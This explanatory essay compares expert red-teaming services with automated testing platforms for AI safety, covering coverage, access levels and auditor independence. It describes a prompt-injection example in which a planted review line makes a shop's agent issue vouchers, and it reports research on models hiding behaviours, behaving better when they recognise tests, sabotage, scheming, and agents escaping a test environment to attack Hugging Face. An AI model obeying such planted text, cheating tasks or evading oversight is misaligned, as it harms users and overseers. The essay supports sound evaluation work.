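# Managed services and software platforms for AI safety testing, and what each means for independence and depth

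## Two ways to deliver an AI safety test

AI safety testing examines an AI system for behaviour that could harm its users, other people or the organisation that runs it. Developers are companies that train AI models, and they test those models. Deployers are organisations that build or run products on models, often ones that another company trained, and they test those products. Both can test in two ways. In a managed service, outside experts do the testing under a contract that sets scope, access, time and reporting. With a testing platform, the organisation runs automated tests itself, using commercial or open-source software. The assessor is whoever carries out or reviews a test.

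The choice between hired experts and a software platform does not by itself determine whether a safety test is independent. Independence means the assessor's freedom from the tested party in payment, scope, method, judgement and publication. Hired experts can lose most of that freedom under their contract, and an outsider with no ties to the company can run the software.

### Red teaming, with a shop as the example

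Most of these tests are a form of red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do. After the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that people in the field mostly used the term for typing hostile prompts at a language model. Red teamers in computer security also attack the software around the model, which takes different skills. The field still has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for AI red teaming, and according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), this has led to concern that some of it is done for show.

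An online shoe shop might rent a model from a developer and use it to run a customer-service agent that answers questions about sizes, looks up orders and can issue a £10 voucher when a parcel is late. This makes the shop a deployer. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) records that an outside firm, Vulcan, tested a real retail customer-service chatbot in a Singapore scheme.

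A red teamer would try to get a voucher without having a late parcel. They might argue with the agent, perhaps by claiming to be the shop's manager. They might also use prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in material an AI system reads to divert it from its user's task. For example, the red teamer posts a review of some boots that ends with a line telling any AI assistant to give the reader a voucher. Later a customer asks whether the boots run small, and the agent reads the reviews. The attack has worked if the agent then gives the customer a voucher.

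Language models' answers vary from one try to the next, so assessors repeat each attack and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, scenarios or testers that succeed. The rate depends heavily on which of these is counted. Suppose the assessor plants 50 different hidden instructions, tries each one 20 times, and gets a voucher in 30 of the 1,000 attempts. The rate per attempt is 3%, but if those 30 vouchers came from ten of the instructions, the rate per instruction is 20%.

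A grader, which can be a person, a rule or another AI model, also has to decide whether an attempt exposed a failure. A rule is enough for the voucher, since the shop's records show whether the agent issued one. But a person or an AI model has to read an answer about the right to return worn shoes to judge whether it is misleading. AI models read faster than people but sometimes misjudge. A later survey, CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design*, examined 23 red-teaming tools, 18 of which could run tests directly. More than half of those 18 used AI graders. The survey found no tool that explicitly provided for human grading, and nothing in the documentation about how reliable the AI graders were.

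### A managed engagement

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI has used individual experts, academic groups and specialist firms for outside testing since 2022. For smaller products, case studies come from a 2025 pilot in Singapore that brought together 17 deployers and 16 testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Several of those firms used software to probe the products, but they provided it as part of a managed service, in which an outside party does the work within an agreed scope.

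The engagement starts with a contract in which the client and the assessor agree which system to test, which harms to test for, how long the work will last and who will read the report. The client usually proposes the priorities first. At OpenAI, internal teams generally set the initial priorities because they know the early test results and the details of the model's development, and external testers then refine or expand the list. Fourtitude.ai, a systems integrator serving the Malaysian market, had three concerns about its customer-service chatbot: racial, cultural and religious harmony; accuracy; and friendliness. Its testing firm, AIDX, examined only the first, as AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) explains.

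Next the client grants access. Some testers get only the public chat window, while an embedded assessor, who works inside a developer for weeks or months, can get access to the company's internal systems. The version tested also matters. OpenAI sometimes gives testers a model without its safeguards, which helps to reveal what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date once the safeguards are added. Testing the live product avoids this problem, but by then customers are already using it. Our shoe shop would probably supply a copy of its agent that issues dummy vouchers.

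The assessor also needs a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, by what route and to whom. Ahmad and colleagues ask, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the shop, one entry might be a bargain hunter who plants instructions in reviews, and another an honest customer whom the agent misleads about the returns deadline. The threat model determines what to try and what counts as a failure. A tester who considers only the bargain hunter may see the agent give a wrong returns deadline and not record it.

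The experts then send a prompt, read the reply and adjust their next attempt. If the agent refuses a plain request for a voucher, a tester may ask it to translate a review that contains the request. OpenAI gives its testers open-ended instructions when it is looking for new risks, and set topics when it wants structured results. Testers record each prompt and reply, the type of problem, a severity rating and often the reason for that rating. In one such campaign, testers found that GPT-4o's speech mode sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice.

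The experts rate each example first. OpenAI's teams then decide whether an existing company policy covers it and, if so, whether it breaches that policy. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, and by their account the company makes the final decision.

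The client receives a private report, fixes what it chooses to and, ideally, arranges a retest. Changi Airport Group, which operates Singapore's main airport, planned its test this way with the Paris firm PRISM Eval. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes a plan to take a baseline measurement of the airport's enquiry chatbot, make improvements and test again to see whether they had worked.

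Published accounts of these tests, where they exist, are usually partial. OpenAI publishes selected details in the system cards that accompany its model launches. The Fourtitude.ai case study describes at length how AIDX attacked the chatbot, but its results chart is a "disguised" illustration, so readers cannot tell how often the attacks succeeded. AIDX also agreed to delete the test data at the end.

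### A platform run

The shop could instead use a testing platform on its agent. It would first have to connect the two, normally through an API, which lets programs exchange messages. This is often harder than it sounds. The developer of Changi's chatbot spent about a week building, testing and documenting the link. In another of the Singapore cases, AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025), the participants had not anticipated how high-volume testing would affect the defences against floods of malicious traffic.

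The shop then picks its attacks. Some tools come with a ready-made set. CSET gives the example of Garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA that focuses on prompt injection. A ready-made set is convenient, but fixed prompts cannot adapt to the agent's replies. Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides a testing framework, but users must supply their own test data and code, which a small shop may be unable to do. Microsoft's PyRIT can use one AI model to attack another.

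After that, running many tests takes little extra work. AIDX applied ten attack methods to 68 test prompts from Fourtitude.ai, which produced 680 attempts. PRISM Eval's software sent the airport's chatbot about 27,000 prompts, refining them as it went.

PRISM Eval used a language model to score the 27,000 replies, which were too many for people to read. Scores ran from −2 (complete refusal) to +4 (full compliance with detailed harmful information), and 3 or more counted as a success for the attacker. Guardrails AI, a San Francisco firm, tested the same chatbot for invented facts, among other things. It used a grader that split each reply into separate claims and checked them against the airport's own information. The firm had to adjust its graders three or four times before they matched the criteria it had discussed with the airport. Reviewers then checked a sample by hand.

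The results appear on a dashboard, typically as success rates by topic with a log of the exchanges behind them. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming* also offers a PDF for executives. The headline figure can be hard to interpret. For example, PRISM Eval and the airport had no accepted threshold for a "sufficiently robust" public chatbot, so they used the airport's internal expectations. AIDX ran the same tests on the model underneath Fourtitude.ai's chatbot, which gave the client a baseline for comparison.

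The main attraction of a platform is probably that it makes tests easy to repeat. When the shop rewrites its returns policy, or the developer replaces the model, the shop can send the same attacks again overnight. Vendors sell their software for this purpose. Check Point's *Automated Red Teaming for AI*, for example, advertises detecting faults that model updates and system changes introduce. But changes to the platform itself can also disrupt repeat tests. When PRISM Eval upgraded its platform halfway through the airport's test, the old scripts stopped working until someone adjusted them.

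CSET found automation frameworks useful for the tedious parts of testing but limited, because they cannot decide which flaws or failures to look for. They also handle only certain kinds of input, so they miss attacks that reach the model another way and bypass its guardrails entirely. Whether a reply is harmful is often a matter of opinion, and CSET expected organisations to keep needing subject experts. For example, if the shoe shop's agent recommends a competitor's boots, the shop has to decide whether that is a failure.

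### Five decisions

The two delivery models can differ in who chooses the scope, who runs the test, who grades it, who holds the results and who may publish them. The usual arrangements are roughly as follows, though contracts vary.

| Decision | Managed service | Testing platform |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scope? | The client first, then the assessor refines it | The client, within what the software can test |
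| Who runs the test? | The assessor's experts | The client's staff |
| Who grades it? | The assessor, with the client deciding what breaches its policies | The vendor's automatic grader, sometimes with the client's settings |
| Who holds the results? | The client and, for as long as the contract allows, the assessor | The client, and the vendor if it hosts the software |
| Who may publish? | The client, unless the contract gives the assessor the right | The client |

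Scope deserves particular attention because it limits what a test can find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them into 45 versions that named different harms with different degrees of precision. They gave every version to the same AI attacker, which went after five models. Changing the kind of harm in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attempt by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack, which shifted them by about 1.31. People may respond to a brief differently from an AI attacker, but the result applies quite directly to platforms, where a low success rate partly reflects what the person who wrote the instructions asked for.

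Buyers can easily overlook who holds the test results. A list of successful attacks on the shop's agent would show anyone who obtained it how to get free vouchers. *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, a buyers' guide from the software-security organisation OWASP, covers both services and tools. According to the summary in Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, buyers should expect specific answers on how long a vendor keeps the data, who can see it and whether outside model companies receive it. The vendor may also belong to a larger security company.

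Publishing test findings can lead to a dispute. In December 2025, the security firm Pen Test Partners disclosed flaws in the customer chatbot of Eurostar, the cross-Channel rail operator. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* reports that Eurostar accused the testers of blackmail. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that the company maintained customer data was never at risk.

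### Mixed forms

Many real tests fit neither column of the table because experts routinely use software. In AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI chatbot* (2025), the testing firm combined its own AI grader with evaluation by subject specialists. The AIDX job took about three weeks, but the first run of tests took only one day. Most of the remaining time went to connecting the systems, discussing results, designing extra tests and writing the report. The organisers of the Singapore pilot concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from test design to interpretation, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*.

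Vendors also sell combinations of the two. Synack's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools to Find AI Security Vulnerabilities in 2026* describes a managed service in which an AI agent attacks continuously and more than 1,500 vetted researchers confirm what it finds. Wallarm's *Red Team* is a screen in the company's software where customers define a paid expert engagement. It looks like a platform, but Wallarm's documentation calls it "not a self-serve testing tool".

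Findings from human testers can also become automated tests. To test its image generator, DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from its outside red teamers, had GPT-4 produce many similar ones, and used a GPT-4 grader to check that the system refused or safely rewrote each request. Ahmad and colleagues recommend this approach partly because human campaigns are expensive and their results become outdated as models change. Outsiders supplied the original attacks, but OpenAI owned the resulting test and could run it at any time.

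Crowdsourced testing draws on many volunteers or members of the public. At DEF CON in 2024, all participants used Inspect to look for ways a single model departed from its published description. They had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to produce the bad output, and a team of human judges assessed every report over the weekend. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes a crowd exercise that Singapore's regulator, IMDA, ran in several languages with the organisation Humane Intelligence.

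An automated test is not necessarily a self-assessment. At the DEF CON event, outsiders ran the software and people did the grading. PRISM Eval's 27,000 prompts also came from an outside firm's software, and that firm's staff were involved throughout. A company can also assess itself without software, by having its own employees attack its agent by hand.

An outsourced test is not necessarily independent either. OpenAI lists independent assessment among its aims for external red teaming because it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest, but the company sets the initial priorities, chooses the model version and judges the findings. Some testing firms also sell related products. Vulcan, the tester in *Jingjai*, a Singapore case study of an internal insurance assistant, also supplies monitoring and custom guardrails. Such a firm might gain from finding more faults, while a firm that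 wants repeat business might gain from finding fewer.

Outside testers can come under pressure to find fewer problems. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, two of whom worked for outsourcing firms that tested other companies' systems. One recalled that by the fifth day of a test, his boss was hinting that they should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. The other had been on a team that managed to pause the sensors feeding an AI weather-prediction system. Leaders had at first liked some of the team's work and thought of using it for publicity, but they ordered the attacks to stop. Two interviews cannot establish how common this pressure is, but both men faced it despite being outsiders to the system they were testing.

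## How access, coverage and timing set the depth of a test

Even testers who face no such pressure can miss a failure that is out of their reach. The depth of a test is how far it reaches into a system's internals, its surroundings and its development history. Depth depends on what the tester is allowed to see and change, which failures the method could find, and when the test takes place.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

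With black-box access, an assessor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs, as the shoe shop's customers can. This is enough to type attacks by hand, run a fixed set of test prompts, or let software vary a prompt until it works.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. Suppose the shop's agent refuses a voucher request 50 times out of 50. The probabilities might show whether it came close to agreeing every time or was never likely to agree, which a tester couldn't tell from the refusals alone.

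White-box access gives the assessor all of the model's internals, including the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the activations (the values the model computes as it handles a prompt) and the gradients (how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output). With gradients, a program can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer, whereas a black-box attacker has to search by trial and error. The assessor can also retrain the model, which helps to show whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it, because a small number of new examples can sometimes bring a hidden ability back.

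Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the case on which later proposals build. Of the ten techniques they list for testing a model directly, black-box access permits four, grey-box access five and white-box access all ten. Their main reason for wanting more than outputs is that a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. One of their examples is a model that panders to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only look for signs of pandering in the model's answers. An auditor with access to the activations can check whether the model registers that a user is conservative or liberal. If it does not, that is stronger evidence that it will not pander.

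"Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can run other tests instead.

The shoe shop rents its model, so it can give an assessor only the model access that the developer gives it, which is usually black-box. But it can also give the assessor access to everything it built itself, including the agent's instructions, the feed of reviews and the rules for issuing vouchers. For a deployer, access to these parts may matter more than access to the model. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* warns that a model with strong benchmark scores may still fail once a company adds its own data, guardrails and multi-step workflows.

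*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the necessary minimum for an informative audit. Assessors can easily query an AI system many times, the method works on any kind of model, and the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. The paper does not specify when an audit needs more than black-box testing.

White-box tools have since had mixed results in experiments. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box and used a second AI model to write many varied prompts.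 The best of them raised the rate to 58.0%. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. One tool, which altered the activations to make models more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3%, as the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have and so misled the investigator.

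The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often failed to use its tools well, so a skilled person or a stronger model might learn more from the internals. The successful black-box tools also needed control over the conversation's raw format, which a public chat window does not provide.

By contrast, in a contest described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), four human teams looked for a model's secret goal. The three teams with access to the model and its training data found it, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. But this is the result of a single team that lacked both the training data and the model's internals, so the contest cannot separate their effects.

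### Three access levels and their costs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it and time to test it. It combines these into three levels for outsiders who test a developer's new model for dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

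| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including versions from earlier in training, a version without safety training, the model's written reasoning, and a switch for the safety filters | Grey-box: retraining on the assessor's own data, word probabilities, sampling settings, the filters' responses | White-box: activations, gradients, retraining towards any goal the assessor defines, direct access to the filters |
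| Information | Minimal, such as the system prompt, the model's tools and a list of safeguards | Substantial, such as tool configurations and detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | Comprehensive, such as the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the results. The levels follow wording in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is also the source of the 20 days. AL1 gives testers more access than the term "black-box" suggests, because it includes a version of the model without safety training, which customers never see. Casper and colleagues count retraining as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put its simpler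 form under grey-box. Readers of a test report therefore can't tell from the label "grey-box" alone whether the testers could retrain the model.

Having a lot of one kind of access cannot fully make up for lacking another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour, is very hard to find from outputs, even for an assessor who has the full training dataset. Extra documents help little when an assessor has only a week to read them, which is about as long as the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. With three weeks or less, assessors can usually run existing tools and catch obvious weaknesses, but cannot build new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

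More access should reduce two kinds of error. A missed danger occurs when a model has a harmful ability and the test does not reveal it. A false alarm occurs when the test makes the model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* lists several causes of misleading results, and most of them are easier to rule out with deeper access:

- A model that refuses to attempt a hacking task may look incapable. A version without safety training shows whether it could have done the task.
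- A task with a fault in it may also make the model look incapable. An assessor with enough time can find the fault and run the test again.
- A model may pass by finding the answer online or exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which makes it look more capable than it is. Its written reasoning may reveal the trick.
- A model may have seen the test questions in training, which also inflates its score. Information about the training data helps the assessor check.

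Charnock and colleagues concede that all this has drawbacks. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and activations and gradients can help reconstruct parts of the weights. A list of ways past the safety filters would be useful to criminals, and an assessor who works for several developers might carry one company's know-how to another. Temporary accounts, activity logs and secure rooms on the developer's premises can serve as safeguards, but running them takes experienced staff, whom the company may not have or may need elsewhere. A long test can also delay a release, or the model may change so much during the test that the assessor has tested the wrong version.

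Assessors, too, need to keep some things private, including their test questions, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. A developer that has seen the questions could train its model to answer them, and it may well see them if it runs an outsider's test on its own computers.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these costs and that AL2 is achievable today. Their confidence about AL3 is less well supported, since by their own account no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

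### Why more attempts cannot repair low coverage

Coverage is the share of possible failures that a testing method could find, given enough attempts. A platform that only sends messages through the shop's chat window will never find that the agent obeys instructions planted in boot reviews, however many messages it sends.

A simple model shows how coverage and effort combine:

chance of finding a weakness = c × [1 − (1 − p)^k]

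Here c is coverage, p is the chance that one attempt exposes a weakness the method can reach, and k is the number of attempts. The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one succeeds. Multiplying by c accounts for weaknesses the method can never reach.

Suppose a platform has a coverage of 0.6 and a 1% chance of success per attempt, and makes 1,000 attempts. Its chance of finding a given weakness is 0.6 × (1 − 0.99^1,000), or about 0.60. If a managed service has a coverage of 0.9 and a 5% chance of success per attempt, but its experts make only 40 attempts, its chance is 0.9 × (1 − 0.95^40), or about 0.78. These values are illustrative assumptions, and measured success rates vary widely with the target and the attacker.

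| Attempts | Platform (c = 0.6, p = 0.01) | Service (c = 0.9, p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

By 1,000 attempts the platform has found practically everything it can, so another 9,000 would add almost nothing. The service exceeds the platform's maximum chance at its 22nd attempt. The shop would gain more from widening the platform's tests, perhaps with ones that plant instructions in reviews. If that raised coverage to 0.8, the same 1,000 attempts would give a chance of about 0.80, slightly better than the service.

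Some evidence suggests that a tool's standard settings can leave large gaps. When Sheshadri and colleagues also gave their AI investigator the results of Petri, an open-source auditing tool, run with its 106 default instructions, the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. It caught in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, models that defer to users who are wrong, but it caught models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. The default instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, a fairly narrow range. Coverage was probably only part of the problem, because the investigator also asked about a third as many questions of its own once it had Petri's summaries to read.

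The setting of a test can also limit its coverage. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data. The models did this when Anthropic's own staff used them, but generally not elsewhere. A test of ordinary customer questions would have had almost no chance of catching them, however many questions it included.

### Twelve releases a year

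The service is ahead so far, but it has tested only once. Suppose the shop updates its agent every month, and each of the twelve releases introduces one new weakness that the next release removes. A service that tests one release finds about 0.8 weaknesses. A platform that tests all twelve finds 12 × 0.60, or about 7.2. The shop would have to hire the experts for at least ten of the twelve releases to find more weaknesses than the platform.

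This result depends heavily on the assumption that weaknesses disappear. If they stay in the product instead, experts who test the December release would find about 9.4 of the twelve, provided that each of their 40 attempts could expose any of them. By then, though, the average weakness would have been open to customers for five and a half months, while a platform would have caught its 7.2 as they arrived. The case for frequent testing therefore rests partly on how many failures it finds and partly on how soon it finds them.

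Several bodies recommend repeated testing for similar reasons. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that AI governance needs ongoing evaluation rather than occasional checks. UK AISI, which developed Inspect, describes an approach in which assessors test a model during training, after significant updates, and when outside developments give users new ways to draw out its abilities.

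The model gives every weakness equal weight, so a £10 voucher and a leak of every customer's address each count as one. It assumes that attempts are independent, although 1,000 variations on one prompt may all fail for the same reason. It also leaves out false alarms. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 1,000 attempts produce about ten false alarms for someone to check, while 40 attempts produce fewer than one. Nobody knows the true value of c, because that would require a list of all the failures, including those no one has found.

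The model also leaves out how much the two methods' blind spots overlap, which matters to an organization considering buying both. If the gaps in their coverage are independent, the platform and the service together miss a given weakness about 9% of the time. If the platform can't reach anything the experts can't reach, they miss it about 14% of the time.

### Testing before the final version

Testing twelve releases still means testing only finished versions. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that outsiders who see only the final version before release arrive too late. The paper's main example is an incident earlier that year in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. Jackson and Ford report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper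 problem* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board to try to cheat on a task, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, to get the answers. A test of the finished model might have revealed a similar tendency, but only after the attack.

Apollo gives three reasons why tests of a model's final version fall short. Some of the worst harm could happen while a developer is still using the model internally. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. And models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had already made the first point in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), arguing that tests before release do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use.

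There is good evidence for the third. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed passages from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 where the model considered that it might be in a test. Its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Reading the reasoning does not fully solve the problem. Anthropic examined the internals of its model Mythos Preview and found unspoken signs of test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for signs that the model put into words. In October 2026, Apollo Research found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less than earlier models, but Apollo was less confident in this result because Argon also remarked much more often that it might be in a test.

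Testing a model during training may reveal problems that tests of the final version miss. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) considers a model that schemes, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals. Tests of the final version would miss this only if the model were careful about when to misbehave and its reasoning had also become too obscure to interpret. Partway through training, one of these conditions might not yet hold, so a bad tendency could show up in an intermediate version, or checkpoint, and be hidden by the end. Apollo is "very uncertain" about this, but thinks it likely that scheming is substantially easier to detect during training. It also plans to carry out these assessments itself, which gives it an interest in the conclusion. Its papers do not independently confirm the other calls for deeper access, because Apollo's chief executive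 co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues, and Casper co-wrote the one by Charnock and colleagues.

The argument counts against both managed services and software platforms when testing begins at the end of development. Experts who have the final version for 20 days have missed the same development history as a platform that runs overnight. Both have a lower c in the detection model because some weaknesses were visible only earlier in development.

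A platform that the developer runs can avoid part of this criticism. The developer has every checkpoint and can test each one automatically while training continues, without delaying the release. It also has white-box access to its own model, so it can look for signs that the model recognises a test but doesn't say so. Apollo recommends that developers start immediately with a version of this, in which an outside evaluator supplies a fixed set of tests and the developer runs them and returns the results. Apollo considers direct access for the evaluator strictly more useful, because the evaluator can then follow up on odd results.

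Even when tests are run early, it matters who acts on the results. In the Hugging Face case, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board in late May, and Jackson and Ford count this among several chances the company missed. Apollo expects developers' own safety teams to be short of time and under pressure to conclude that a problem is easy to fix. Outsiders would also have little reason to trust a developer's word that its checkpoints were clean. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that internal teams know their systems deeply, while outside assessors can offer independent methods and a fresh view.

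A platform also covers only part of what a developer would need to show. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests find no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to do so during internal use, and that the developer would notice if the model reasoned about doing so. Testing a finished model mainly supports the second claim. Automated tests of checkpoints could add evidence on how a tendency arose, but someone still has to examine the training data, the records of internal use and the company's response to warnings. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to give embedded assessors the same access for this work as their own highly privileged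 employees.

The shoe shop cannot test earlier versions of a model it rents, whether it hires experts or buys a platform, so it has to rely on the developer or on whoever assessed the developer. But Apollo's point about procedures also applies to the shop. An assessor could ask who reads the agent's voucher log, how often, and whether that person can switch the agent off.

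## How payment and publication rights affect independence

Suppose an assessor finds that nobody at the shoe shop reads the voucher log. The shop may not welcome the news, and it decides whether to hire that assessor again. Whether the finding survives into a report that anyone else can read depends on five parts of independence:

- Payment: who provides the assessor's income, and whether the amount depends on the result.
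- Selection: who chooses the assessor, and who can replace them.
- Scope: who decides what the assessor may examine, by which methods and for how long.
- Judgement: who decides whether a finding counts as a failure, and how serious it is.
- Publication: who decides which findings reach people outside the company.

An assessor can have some of these freedoms without the others. A consumer group might choose and pay a tester, but the shop could still limit the tester to its public chat window. Or the shop might pay for the test under a contract that lets the tester publish everything. The right to publish matters more to the shop's customers, who learn nothing from a private report, than to its engineers, who can act on one.

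Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue for grading independence rather than treating it as yes or no. Their scale for who controls the auditor has four steps: the company itself, a second team under the same managers, a separate organisation that the company pays, and one that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. Most hired testers reach the third step. Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade who could have altered the evidence and whether the auditor relies on the same technical components as the system under test. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an audit by someone with no ties to the company still scores badly if the evidence is a log that the company could have edited.

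### Why a client-paid assessor may be lenient

An assessor who reports every fault may lose the client. One who overlooks a few may lose their reputation if somebody finds out. A simple inequality sets the two risks against each other:

leniency pays when d × V > q × L

Here V is the profit the assessor expects from future work with the client, d is how much a harsh report lowers the chance of getting that work, q is the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and L is what the assessor would then lose, mostly through other clients leaving.

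Suppose the shop's tester expects £20,000 of future profit from the shop, and a harsh report would cut the chance of getting it by 30 percentage points. Honesty then costs £6,000 on average. If exposure would cost the tester £100,000 but has only a 2% chance of happening, leniency costs £2,000 on average, so it is more profitable than honesty. If the chance of exposure is 20%, leniency costs £20,000 and honesty is more profitable. The figures are invented, but they show why a fixed fee isn't enough, since the fee for the current job doesn't appear in the inequality.

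Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Frontier AI Auditing* about assessors of the most capable models. They want payment to be independent of results, but add that an assessor may still believe future work or continued access to models depends on favourable findings. For these assessors, V therefore includes access as well as money. It can also include consulting fees, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats acting as both auditor and consultant as a serious conflict of interest.

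A large V matters less to an assessor with many clients. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI assessors could stay under such a limit, because so few companies build frontier models. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess those companies, so they have experienced this pressure but would also benefit from more demand for audits.

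### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change these incentives comes from industrial pollution. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays an audit firm, which visits three times, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened even though audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence for a false report.

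Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old rules and placed 233, chosen at random, in a new scheme with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
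- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

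Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of airborne particle readings at these plants as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors' particle readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
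|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New scheme | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new scheme cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors in the scheme still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the engineers found.

Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the new scheme. The improvement therefore came from the same firms reporting more truthfully under different incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This counts against a pessimistic view in psychology, which Duflo and colleagues cite, that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a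 client's interests.

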